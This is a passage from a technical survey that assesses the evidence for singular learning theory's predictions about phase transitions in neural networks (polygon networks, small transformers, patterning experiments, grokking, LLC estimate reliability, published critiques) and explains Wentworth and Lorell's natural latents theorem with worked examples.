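If the sampler used the half, the paper's constant implies that the 5-gon should still have been ahead by about 17 to 1 at *n* = 1,000, but the 6-gon dominates the samples there. The sampling code may also have left out the half, in which case 601 is the right prediction and the agreement is genuine. Otherwise the agreement is partly luck. With the half included, a crossover between 600 and 700 would require a constant between about −3.4 and −2.6 instead of +2.75. The omitted terms might be large enough to account for that difference, but nobody predicted that they would be.

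The sharpness of the switch could help to decide between the full squared error and half of it. With the full squared error, the odds should move from nine to one in favor of the 5-gon to nine to one in favor of the 6-gon over about 240 data points. With half the squared error, and a constant that puts the switch in the right place, the same change should take about 570. Chance differences between datasets would make both figures less exact, but the network is tiny, so repeating the experiment with a clearly stated likelihood would take little compute.

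The main conclusion holds whether the loss is the full squared error or half of it. The natural alternative is classical theory, which gives every solution in an 18-parameter network the same complexity, 9. The complexity terms then cancel, and only the prior favors the 5-gon over the 6-gon. With the full squared error, the 6-gon should become dominant at about *n* = 134 and be favored by nearly 2,000 to 1 at *n* = 500. With half, it should become dominant at about *n* = 268 and be favored by about 11 to 1 at *n* = 500. Chen and colleagues found that the 5-gon was still dominant at *n* = 500. Unknown constants could also be added to the classical formula, but explaining a switch at *n* = 650 would require one of about 13 with the full squared error, or nearly 7 with half. Differences in LLC explain most of the delay without any such adjustment.

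Several results would have counted against the prediction. The 6-gon might have dominated from the start, the 5⁺-gon might have dominated at some sample size where the samples are reliable, or the 5-gon might have stayed dominant at every size the sampler could handle. Any of these would have shown that Watanabe's theorem doesn't describe this network at a few hundred data points, though none would have refuted the theorem itself. The exact position of the switch was a weaker test, because the formula's constant allowed such a wide range of positions.

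### From more data to more training

Stochastic gradient descent follows a single parameter setting instead of a whole posterior, usually on a fixed dataset. Networks trained this way also change suddenly. The loss may stay level for a long time and then drop to a new plateau within a few steps. Chen and colleagues call these changes dynamical transitions, to distinguish them from Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior moves as the sample size grows.

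The free energy formula doesn't include training steps. To connect it to training, Chen and colleagues conjectured that whenever training takes a network from one solution to another, there is some sample size at which the same two solutions switch order in posterior probability. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It doesn't require either solution to be the most probable overall.

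Their evidence comes from training the polygon network on 1,000 data points. In one experiment they started training near a 4-gon, so that the network would pass through high-loss solutions and transitions would be easier to observe. In another they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at *n* = 100. The runs paused at loss values that matched polygons in the catalogue. In a typical run with transitions, the network moved from one kind of 4-gon to another and then to a 5-gon. The estimated LLC stepped up each time the loss stepped down.

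The hypothesis requires the LLC to rise. If the new solution had a lower loss, a lower LLC and a lower constant, it would have the lower free energy at every sample size, and the posterior would never have concentrated around the old one. Chen and colleagues checked the observed transitions by plotting the free energies of the solutions involved. They found a crossover for all but two transitions. Those two were inconclusive because any crossover would come at such a small sample size that the constants and the errors in the estimated LLCs could determine whether it occurs.

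The opposing staircases do little to favour the hypothesis over a rival account that doesn't rely on a Bayesian posterior. When the 18 families of solutions are listed from highest loss to lowest, their estimated LLCs rise almost without exception. Any process that moved from one of these solutions to another with lower loss would therefore nearly always increase the LLC, whether or not it involved Bayesian learning. Researchers who study deep linear networks, which have no ReLU, had also found that training tends to move from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with low loss. They explained this by the slopes and saddle points that training passes on the way, without mentioning a posterior, and their explanation also implies opposing staircases.

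The posterior's clearest switch with six features, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never appeared in training. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which is only that training transitions have Bayesian counterparts, not the reverse. A high ridge between the two polygons might keep training from crossing, whereas the posterior can concentrate in a region however hard it is to reach. Training did go from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, but the posterior should make that transition at about *n* = 380, just below the range where Chen and colleagues trust their samples. So for six features, only the formula connects the transition they confirmed by sampling with the different ones they observed in training.

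*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to supply the missing theory. It argues that stochastic gradient descent behaves in the long run like diffusion through a porous material, whose pores the learning coefficient describes. If that is right, it would give a reason for training to favour roughly the same regions as the posterior. But the link remains a conjecture. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, describes it as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to ordinary training.

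### What would refute the antecedent hypothesis

The clearest counterexample would be a transition in training at which both the loss and the LLC fell, with no difference in the constants large enough to compensate. Chen and colleagues state the hypothesis for every transition in training, so one such case would refute it. They also say, more cautiously, that they expect antecedents for "many" transitions, and a single exception would do little to weaken that claim.

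A run with several transitions provides a stricter test. If the constants are equal, the crossovers can come in the right order only if each transition reduces the loss by less per unit of LLC than the one before. In the polygon network, the move from the 4-gon to the 5-gon reduces the loss by about 0.018 per unit of LLC, and the next move, to the 5⁺-gon, by about 0.005. The other sequences follow the same pattern, though in one of them the margin is small. This is better evidence than the staircases alone, because loss could easily fall and LLC rise without following this pattern.

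A defender of the hypothesis could explain away an apparent counterexample by blaming the unknown constants or the LLC estimate. The estimate is harder to blame in the polygon network, because theorists can check it against exact values for the best solutions. The estimated LLC was 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, compared with true values of 7 and 8.5. For larger networks, nobody has a catalogue of solutions or their exact LLCs, so testing the hypothesis there also tests the estimator.

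## Singular learning theory's predictions on ordinary training runs

Nobody can calculate where a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, should switch from one solution to another, because there is no catalogue of its solutions. The free energy formula also doesn't cover gradient descent. The remaining expectation is looser: training should pass through distinct stages, and more accurate solutions should usually have a higher LLC. Researchers, many of them at Timaeus, have looked for this pattern in ordinary training runs.

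### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers and estimated the LLC throughout training. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. The team marked a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in what the network did between boundaries.

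In its first stage, which lasted 900 steps, the language model learned to predict each token from the one before it. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three and four tokens. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a pair of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "the cat" has appeared in the text, a network with this circuit can predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The regression model first predicted zero regardless of its examples, then learned to use them, and over two further stages got worse on unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage of either model.

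Eight of the ten stages matched a visible change, but the team described these changes after the fact. The theory supplied the rule for drawing boundaries, which limited the team's freedom. It didn't imply which ability would appear in which stage, and a network learns so much early in training that almost any long interval would contain something new. A comparison with randomly drawn boundaries would have been useful. The team tried standard measures of the loss's curvature on the regression model, and these showed no clear boundaries. Training from other random starting points gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title, but they leave it to future work to establish that changes in the LLC have any causal effect.

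In one result that looks bad for the theory, the regression model's LLC fell markedly between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while its performance on typical inputs kept improving. A simultaneous fall in loss and LLC would refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, unless the constants made up the difference. The team suggests that the LLC fell partly because many weights in the network's final layers shrank to zero, so the output stopped depending on many other parameters, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem. A defender could reply that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, whereas these estimates come from the middle of training, and that nobody has identified two separate solutions on either side of the change. The result is a candidate counterexample, and would become a real one if someone identified the solutions and confirmed their LLCs.

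### A general solution that fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the theory to explain a change that other researchers had already seen. Their 2.65-million-parameter transformers read sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example contained eight numbers and an output that a hidden linear rule produced from them, plus some noise. The rules came from a fixed list of *M* rules.

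A network can solve this problem by memorising the list and working out which rules fit the examples so far, or by using ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule. Memorising is more accurate on the training data because the hidden rule is always on the list. Yet for lists of intermediate length, networks first approach ridge regression and only later memorise. Panwar and colleagues had already reported this in 2024, so it does not count as a prediction of the theory.

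But the explanation also implies that, as the list grows, memorising should gain less accuracy over ridge regression and require a higher LLC. With a short list, memorising should be simpler and more accurate, so a network should go straight to it. With a longer list, ridge regression should come first because it is simpler. With a very long list, the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

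Carroll and colleagues then estimated the LLCs of fully trained networks. The memorising networks' LLC rose with *M* and passed the ridge networks' LLC at about the list length where the temporary ridge phase begins. This is the best evidence in the paper, since the crossing could have occurred at a different length or not at all.

Two other findings fit less well. The memorising networks' LLC stopped rising once *M* exceeded 32, which surprised the team and may mean that these networks memorised the list imperfectly. The theory also implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have had too little training or capacity, or lost their ability to change, or that the result may reflect a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Until someone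 distinguishes between these explanations, it is unclear what the failure is evidence against.

### The same staircase with rewards

Elliott and colleagues did derive their prediction before testing it. They replaced the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would with the best possible behaviour, and proved a version of the free energy formula for it. From this they predicted that training would go from simple behaviour with high regret to complex behaviour with low regret.

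One test of the prediction used an agent looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese where it could. Finally it went directly to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. At each change, the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose.

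This was a safe prediction because rival accounts imply the same opposing staircases, as they did for the polygon network. The experiment shows that the pattern appears in a wider range of systems, but it is weak evidence that the free energy formula explains the pattern.

### Using the theory to change what a network learns

An intervention is harder to fit to a theory afterwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to choose training data that would produce a particular internal structure. Their tool is the susceptibility, which measures how a quantity averaged over the posterior responds when a training example gets slightly more weight. If *χ* is a table of susceptibilities, a small change d*h* in the data should change the structure by

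d*μ* = *χ* d*h*.

To get a desired d*μ*, they solve this equation for the smallest suitable d*h*.

Wang and Murfet first applied the method to the induction circuit, using the same language model design as Hoogland and colleagues. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the circuit. For each of four weights on those tokens, they trained four networks. The circuit almost never formed when the weight was zero, and it formed sooner when the weight was doubled or quadrupled. The networks with quadruple weight often had three induction heads (the components that do the copying) instead of the usual one or two.

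Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of each effect, but anyone who knew that these tokens mostly occur in repeated phrases could have done the same. If predicting repetitions doesn't lower the loss, training puts little pressure on a network to learn to copy. The experiment mainly supports susceptibilities as an instrument, because they identified the right tokens without labels.

A second experiment tests the theory more directly. Li and colleagues had trained transformers to tell correctly nested strings of brackets, such as "(())", from badly nested ones, such as "))((". They excluded from the training data every badly nested string with equal numbers of left and right brackets, so a network could get a perfect score by checking the nesting or merely by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the excluded strings reveals which rule it learned.

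When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula implies that the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured which training strings would raise each rule's LLC, generated more of both kinds, and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

The first dataset contained extra strings that were correctly nested except for a surplus pair of closing brackets at the end. As intended, these strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule and barely changed that of the counting rule. All 100 networks trained on this dataset learned the counting rule. Their average accuracy on the left-out strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for networks trained on the original data.

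The second dataset was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule. Instead it lowered both LLCs, and lowered the nesting rule's much more. The difference between them still shifted in favour of nesting, and average accuracy rose to 0.497. So the prediction about the LLCs was wrong, but their difference was still linked to the outcome. Wang and Murfet think their linear approximation may have failed because the equation holds only for very small changes to the data, and theirs was large.

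These are the clearest successful predictions so far on networks that gradient descent trained, but they concern direction and not size. With equal losses and equal constants, the posterior odds between two solutions are

*n*^(difference in LLC).

With 10,000 data points, an LLC advantage of 1 should give posterior odds of 10,000 to 1. Networks trained on the original data split about two to one, with the majority counting and the rest checking nesting. If gradient descent sampled from the posterior, that split would require the two LLCs to differ by less than 0.1, or the constants to cancel most of the difference. That is possible, but it seems likelier that the LLC affects the odds much less in training than in the posterior. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between training and the posterior is a hypothesis. They could test it further by comparing the LLC differences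 they measured with the proportions of networks that learned each rule.

Other recent work has extended SLT's measurement tools more than it has tested the predicted phase transitions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to group tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. It found 510 interpretable clusters, about half of which matched features found by an unrelated method, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Timaeus wrote in *Timaeus in 2024* that its papers "verify key predictions" of SLT. The more cautious account in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, seems better justified. It describes the work on LLC jumps as limited so far to relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

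### How long a transition takes

Lakkapragada tried to predict when a transition would happen, using grokking as the test case. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and much later starts to get new cases right. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours, showing each network 40 per cent of the possible pairs. Grokking occurred in 168 of the networks.

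In 1889 Svante Arrhenius proposed that the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy. By analogy, Lakkapragada suggested that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on how much its free energy changes. This rate law doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorems, so its failure would not count against them.

Across the 168 networks, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time had the slope Lakkapragada expected, but it explained little of the variation. It is also unclear which way the line should slope. The paper defines the change in free energy as the earlier value minus the later one, which should be positive if free energy falls, yet describes it as negative. With that definition, the printed formula implies a rising line, but the paper treats a falling line as confirmation. The formula and this interpretation would agree if the plot used the opposite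 sign convention. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok. Some of them might have grokked with more training, so the sample probably includes too few slow transitions.

A more basic problem is that Arrhenius's law concerns a barrier, the energy that molecules need before they can react, and not the difference between the energies at the start and the end. Hydrogen and oxygen release a lot of energy when they form water, but a mixture of them can sit at room temperature for years because few of the molecules have enough energy to get over the barrier. A catalyst speeds up the reaction by lowering the barrier, without changing the difference. Lakkapragada measured a difference and left the estimation of barriers to future work. The experiment therefore didn't test Arrhenius's law, and even a close fit would have needed a separate argument that barriers vary with differences.

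A second experiment used 60 networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues designed, which often go through several transitions in one run. Lakkapragada smoothed each loss curve and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total decrease. The fitted line now sloped upwards, but a cruder method without smoothing gave a downward slope. Lakkapragada reasonably called this inconclusive. Because the direction of the slope depended on how a transition was defined, anyone repeating the experiment should choose the definition before seeing the results.

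### How reliable the LLC estimates are

All these tests depend on estimates of the LLC. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the usual sampling method is not guaranteed to have converged, and that convergence is hard to check without a known value for comparison.

Lakkapragada tested the accuracy of LLC estimates in two kinds of network. The first maps 100 numbers to *r* numbers and back to 100, and its LLC is 100*r* − 0.5*r*². A curve fitted to the estimates had coefficients of 87.3 and −0.429, so it had the right shape but was roughly 13 per cent too low. In the second, the polygon network, the estimates for the two main solutions were 6 to 10 per cent too high. Errors of this size matter little when the LLC changes severalfold, but they could reverse the order of two solutions whose LLCs are close.

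The second check went worse. A polynomial of degree *d* has *d* + 1 coefficients, none of them redundant, so its LLC should be (*d* + 1)/2. Lakkapragada's estimates, for degrees up to about 1,000, were lower. The proposed explanation is that restricting the inputs to an interval such as −0.5 to 0.5 lets different coefficients produce the same function. That can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have identical coefficients.

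A better explanation is that the estimator couldn't detect most of the coefficients. In that interval, *x*⁵⁰⁰ is never larger than about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so the sampler can change the coefficient of *x*⁵⁰⁰ enormously without visibly affecting the loss. Each polynomial also had only 500 data points to fit, so at the highest degrees many different polynomials pass through all of them. The true LLC describes what happens with unlimited data, so an estimate can be a good measure of what 500 points can reveal and still be a poor measure of the true LLC.

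### Simple parameters and simple functions

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse objected in 2023 to a broader claim that some readers had taken from SLT, that it explains why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images and do well on new ones, whereas a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points would predict new points terribly. SLT seemed to explain the difference because the posterior favours solutions with a low LLC, which sounds like a preference for simple functions. Skalse argues that a low LLC doesn't imply a simple function, because the LLC depends on how the parameters encode the function, and a perverse encoding can give a complicated function a low LLC.

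Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters. Skalse argues that *x*⁴ has a lower LLC here than a simpler function. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who later wrote *Patterning* with Wang, replied that he wasn't sure. He was right to doubt it, because if the data determine all five coefficients, each adds ½ to the LLC whether or not it is zero, so every function in the family has an LLC of 2.5. The next term in the free energy then favours a constant over *x*⁴.

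Skalse's general point is still correct, as the one-parameter function (1 − *w*³)*x*⁴ shows. At *w* = 0 the function is *x*⁴, the loss rises only as *w*⁶, and the LLC is 1/6. At *w* = 1 the function is zero everywhere, the loss rises as the square of the distance from that point, and the LLC is ½, so the more complicated function, *x*⁴, has the lower LLC.

Murfet accepted the general point too. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he separated the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought SLT came close to answering the first, apart from several technical gaps, but was far from answering the second. He agreed that some introductory posts had misled readers about this, and said the theory's value for now was in understanding phase transitions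 and emergent structure. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of those posts, called the polynomial example pathological and expected LLC and simplicity to correlate in real networks. Skalse expected this too, but said it was an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Skalse also thought SLT might well help explain phase shifts, so this objection doesn't undermine the predictions about stages. It matters more for safety, because researchers can infer from a jump in a system's LLC that something about the solution has changed, but not that the system now follows a more complicated rule.

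### Searching locally

Skalse accepted that SLT describes a Bayesian learner, because in experiments gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher, objects that the two learn differently. A Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the parameters, while gradient descent uses only information about the neighbourhood of its current setting, so it can reach a good solution only if some path leads there.

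Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal pieces and none of them helps until all are in place. Bushnaq estimates that a local search would need about e^(1000*c*) steps to find it, for some constant *c*. If the network can instead build the solution in useful chunks of 50 pieces, each chunk takes about e^(50*c*) steps. With *c* = 0.1, the first search takes about 10⁴³ steps, while building all 20 chunks takes about 3,000. Bushnaq presents this as a rough picture that he hasn't worked out properly or tested.

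Parity problems demonstrate the gap between the two kinds of learner. The task is to say whether a secret subset of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones. A learner that could weigh all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets would need little more than 100 examples, since each example rules out about half of those remaining. Gradient descent gets almost no signal from a partly correct subset, so it can't find a large secret subset in any practical time.

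Researchers who use SLT generally don't claim that gradient descent and Bayesian learning are the same outside toy models. Carroll and colleagues refer to a still-unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection", in which the loss and the LLC are central. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an unknown principle can't be used to predict when or where a transition will happen.

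Bushnaq expects the time to reach a solution to depend mostly on how wide the connections are between its region and the rest of the landscape, which suggests measuring that width. It would be the counterpart of the barrier that Lakkapragada's experiment lacked. Narrow connections could also explain why networks with long lists of rules never left ridge regression, although the free energy formula implies that they eventually should.

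### The large-sample limit

Skalse also complained that SLT's main results hold only in the limit of infinite data. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who has worked on LLC estimates, develops this into an objection that would apply even if gradient descent were perfectly Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact with enough data, but argues that a realistic network may need an amount of data exponential in some power of its number of parameters.

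The one-parameter loss *w*⁴ + 0.000001*w*² illustrates the problem. Very close to zero the second term is larger, so the true LLC is ½. But the second term is larger only where both terms are below 10⁻¹², and a learner with *n* data points can't distinguish differences in loss much smaller than 1/*n*. With fewer than about a trillion data points, the learner therefore behaves almost as if the LLC were ¼. The second term removes the singularity that the theorem is about, but has no noticeable effect on learning in practice.

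Vaintrob expects real networks to contain many such small terms, because almost any small change would break an exact singularity. One example is splitting a large matrix from a trained network into two thinner ones. SLT makes an interesting prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, most of them fall off smoothly, roughly as *i*^(−0.3) to *i*^(−0.5) for the *i*th value. With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandth is still 6 per cent of the first, and no gap separates large values from small ones. According to Vaintrob, the SLT prediction is then wrong even about the rate at which free energy grows with *n*.

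The other example is modular addition, the task in Lakkapragada's first experiment. For a version trained on squared error, mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts the free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The main term in the free energy comes from each neuron drawing its weights from a shared distribution, and no single singular point determines it. This term can also be irrational, whereas an LLC must be a rational number.

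Vaintrob seems to have held a different view earlier. A commenter who had worked with the same collaborator, and who was apparently Vaintrob, told Skalse that realistic networks have enough data to show approximate singularities, and that the difference between gradient descent and sampling was the more important problem. In the later essay, Vaintrob still praises Timaeus's experiments but objects to the label, arguing that they measure general thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy and susceptibility, and don't need the singular limit to hold.

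The estimates seem to behave this way for Lakkapragada's polynomials, whose apparent LLC at 500 data points is well below the true LLC. Watanabe's theorem doesn't guarantee that the apparent LLC has the properties researchers want, although a defender of SLT could reasonably say that it is the useful one because it describes the learner people actually have.

Researchers can test which view is right for a given network. If the singular limit applies, the LLC estimate for a fixed solution should level off as they increase the *n* used in the estimate. Vaintrob believes it doesn't come close to leveling off in the regimes of interest. If the estimates for Wang and Murfet's bracket networks kept changing with *n*, the retraining results would still hold, but they would support a general connection between free energy and learning rather than Watanabe's account of singularities.

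## What natural latents are and what would count against them

Singular learning theory is about when a network changes from one solution to another, and doesn't predict which concepts the network will use or whether a person could recognise them. John Wentworth's research programme addresses these questions using natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell define in their September 2025 paper. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. If this can happen with an AI system and the people who built it, those people might look inside the system and find nothing that corresponds to their own concepts.

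In their paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of data in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the data with a latent, Λ, which is a variable the agent infers rather than observes. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be translated into Bob's terms, whatever those terms are.

### Mediation and redundancy

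A latent mediates between the parts if, for anyone who knows its value, neither part carries further information about the other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

It is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ for which

Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed box. The temperature is redundant because two small chunks of the gas, some distance apart, give practically the same value. Even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds fix the temperature to within about a millionth of a degree. Mediation comes from chaos. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so the details of one chunk soon provide no information about the details of the other. According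 to *The Plan*, only the total energy (or equivalently the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. This result hardly depends on the observer, since a superintelligence with the slightest uncertainty about the starting conditions would be left with the same few numbers as a human physicist.

Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the parts for someone who knows Λ. The redundancy error is the entropy of Λ for someone who has seen only one part. The approximate conditions are

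I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Entropy, *H*, measures uncertainty as the average of −log₂ P over the possible values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

### Why the translation works

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's could in principle work out the value of Alice's.

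The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because Bob's latent mediates between them. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so it must be independent of itself. If it takes some value with probability *p*, then *p* = *p* × *p*, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Alice's latent therefore has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

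The argument still works when there are small errors. Given Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error of Bob's latent plus the two redundancy errors of Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is easy to guess from the second unless the coin is nearly fair, and on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. Their general bound implies that the bias determines the first majority to within 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

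They also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that covers every mediating latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could choose X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. So the guarantee holds only for natural latents. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are one variable under different names.

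However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract the information about Alice's latent that Bob's contains. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁. It would mediate, and it would determine Alice's latent, but nobody without the key could translate it into hers.

### What the agents must agree on

Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and they must divide the data into those two parts in the same way. They may disagree about everything else. Each agent's latent only has to mediate between X₁ and X₂ under that agent's own model.

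Requiring identical predictions is strict, since an AI system much more capable than people would presumably predict better than they do. Nearly identical predictions aren't enough, at least when KL divergence measures the difference, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their counterexample, a million random bits enter a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is only about 50 bits, because that much evidence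 would convert either agent to the other's view.

One commenter saw nothing wrong with this outcome, because the agents hold very different views about the channel and a short scientific paper can also change how researchers divide their subject into concepts. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who needs the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound for latents constructed in one particular way, and called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. The theorem therefore offers little assurance so far about a system that predicts somewhat better than its designers.

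### A shared bit, with and without noise

The conditions are easiest to check in a system built from three coin tosses. S is the result of a fair coin toss. X₁ consists of a copy of S and a private toss N₁, and X₂ consists of another copy of S and its own private toss N₂.

S is an exact natural latent here. Each part contains S, so H(S | X₁) and H(S | X₂) are both zero. Given S, only the private tosses are still uncertain, and these are independent, so the mediation error is zero too. Bob might prefer a more elaborate latent, such as S together with N₁, which also mediates and, as the theorem requires, determines S.

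Now flip the copy in X₂ with probability 0.01. S still mediates, because the flip has nothing to do with X₁, and X₁ still reveals S. But someone who sees only X₂ will be wrong about S one time in a hundred, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(S | X₂) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Redundancy fails by that amount. The theorem's bound can't be improved in this case, because Bob could use X₂ as his latent, which would leave him with exactly 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S.

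No choice of latent would eliminate the errors. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to results from the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information two observers can each extract from their own data and be certain to agree on. Aaron Wyner measured the least information that a complete explanation of their correlation must contain. Mutual information always lies between these quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. Without the flips, all three are 1 bit. With them, the Gács–Körner quantity drops to 0, the mutual information is 0.92 bits and Wyner's quantity is 0.99 bits. However rare the flips are, they make every combination of values possible, so there is nothing the observers are certain to agree on. In practice, whether a variable counts as a natural latent therefore depends on how much error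 someone allows.

### One theorem and two claims about the world

A proof is enough to establish the translation theorem, but its relevance depends on two further claims. The first is that important variables, such as temperatures, species and the things people have words for, at least approximately satisfy the theorem's conditions. The second is that people and trained networks represent those variables. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page divides Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis in much the same way.

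Either claim could be true without the other. Networks might not track some natural latents, because doing so doesn't reduce the loss. People and networks might also share concepts that aren't natural latents, because the networks learned from what people wrote.

The claim about the environment can be refuted one variable at a time. If two distant chunks of gas stayed correlated after an observer accounted for temperature, temperature alone would not be a natural latent. This happens when the observer doesn't know how much gas is in the box, because both chunks will be dense or both will be thin, whatever the temperature. The obvious fix is to add the number of molecules to the latent. In an earlier essay, Wentworth and Lorell set readers a similar exercise, which was to find a subtlety that spoils one of the examples and then find a natural latent that accounts for it.

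A theorist can add a variable to repair a proposed natural latent only if that variable can be recovered from either part. Without this requirement, the theorist could keep adding variables and no result would count against the proposal. The number of molecules meets the requirement because each chunk reveals the density, but information contained in only one chunk would not.

A single failure wouldn't much weaken a claim about important variables in general. A better test would use a list chosen in advance, perhaps of a hundred common nouns, and an equal number of arbitrary variables invented for comparison. If the nouns satisfied the conditions for a natural latent no more often than the arbitrary variables did, it would be hard to maintain that the conditions pick out the concepts people care about.

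### How much error to allow

A strict limit on error would rule out even the standard examples. The coin's bias has infinite error under the formula H(Λ | X₁), because no finite number of tosses determines a real number exactly. Carol's majority in effect rounds the bias to "above half" or "below half", a value that is easy to recover. But her two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained. Coarser rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation.

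There is a gentler measure of redundancy, which is how much the second part would add to what the first already reveals about the latent. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) proves that a latent that does well by this measure implies the existence of another that does comparably well by the strict one. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) uses the gentler measure to derive a rule that holds for any latent and any distribution:

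sum of the two redundancy errors = information in the latent − information the parts share + mediation error.

For the noisy bit, this gives 1 − 0.92 + 0 = 0.08 bits, as before. For the coin's bias, the result is less favorable: half a bit, however long the runs are. The bias mediates exactly, but a second run of tosses doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information about the bias. The same reasoning applies to the temperature of a gas.

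Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error. If X₁ and X₂ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the latent leaves a correlation of *r* unexplained, the smallest achievable errors are

mediation error = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²),

redundancy error per part = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + *r*)].

With ρ = 0.8, a latent that explains everything has a redundancy error of 0.42 bits per part. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained reduces the redundancy error to 0.26 bits. At the best balance, both errors are about 0.16 bits, rising to about 0.2 bits as ρ approaches 1. Requiring errors below 0.1 bits would therefore mean accepting the noisy copy of S and rejecting the temperature of a gas.

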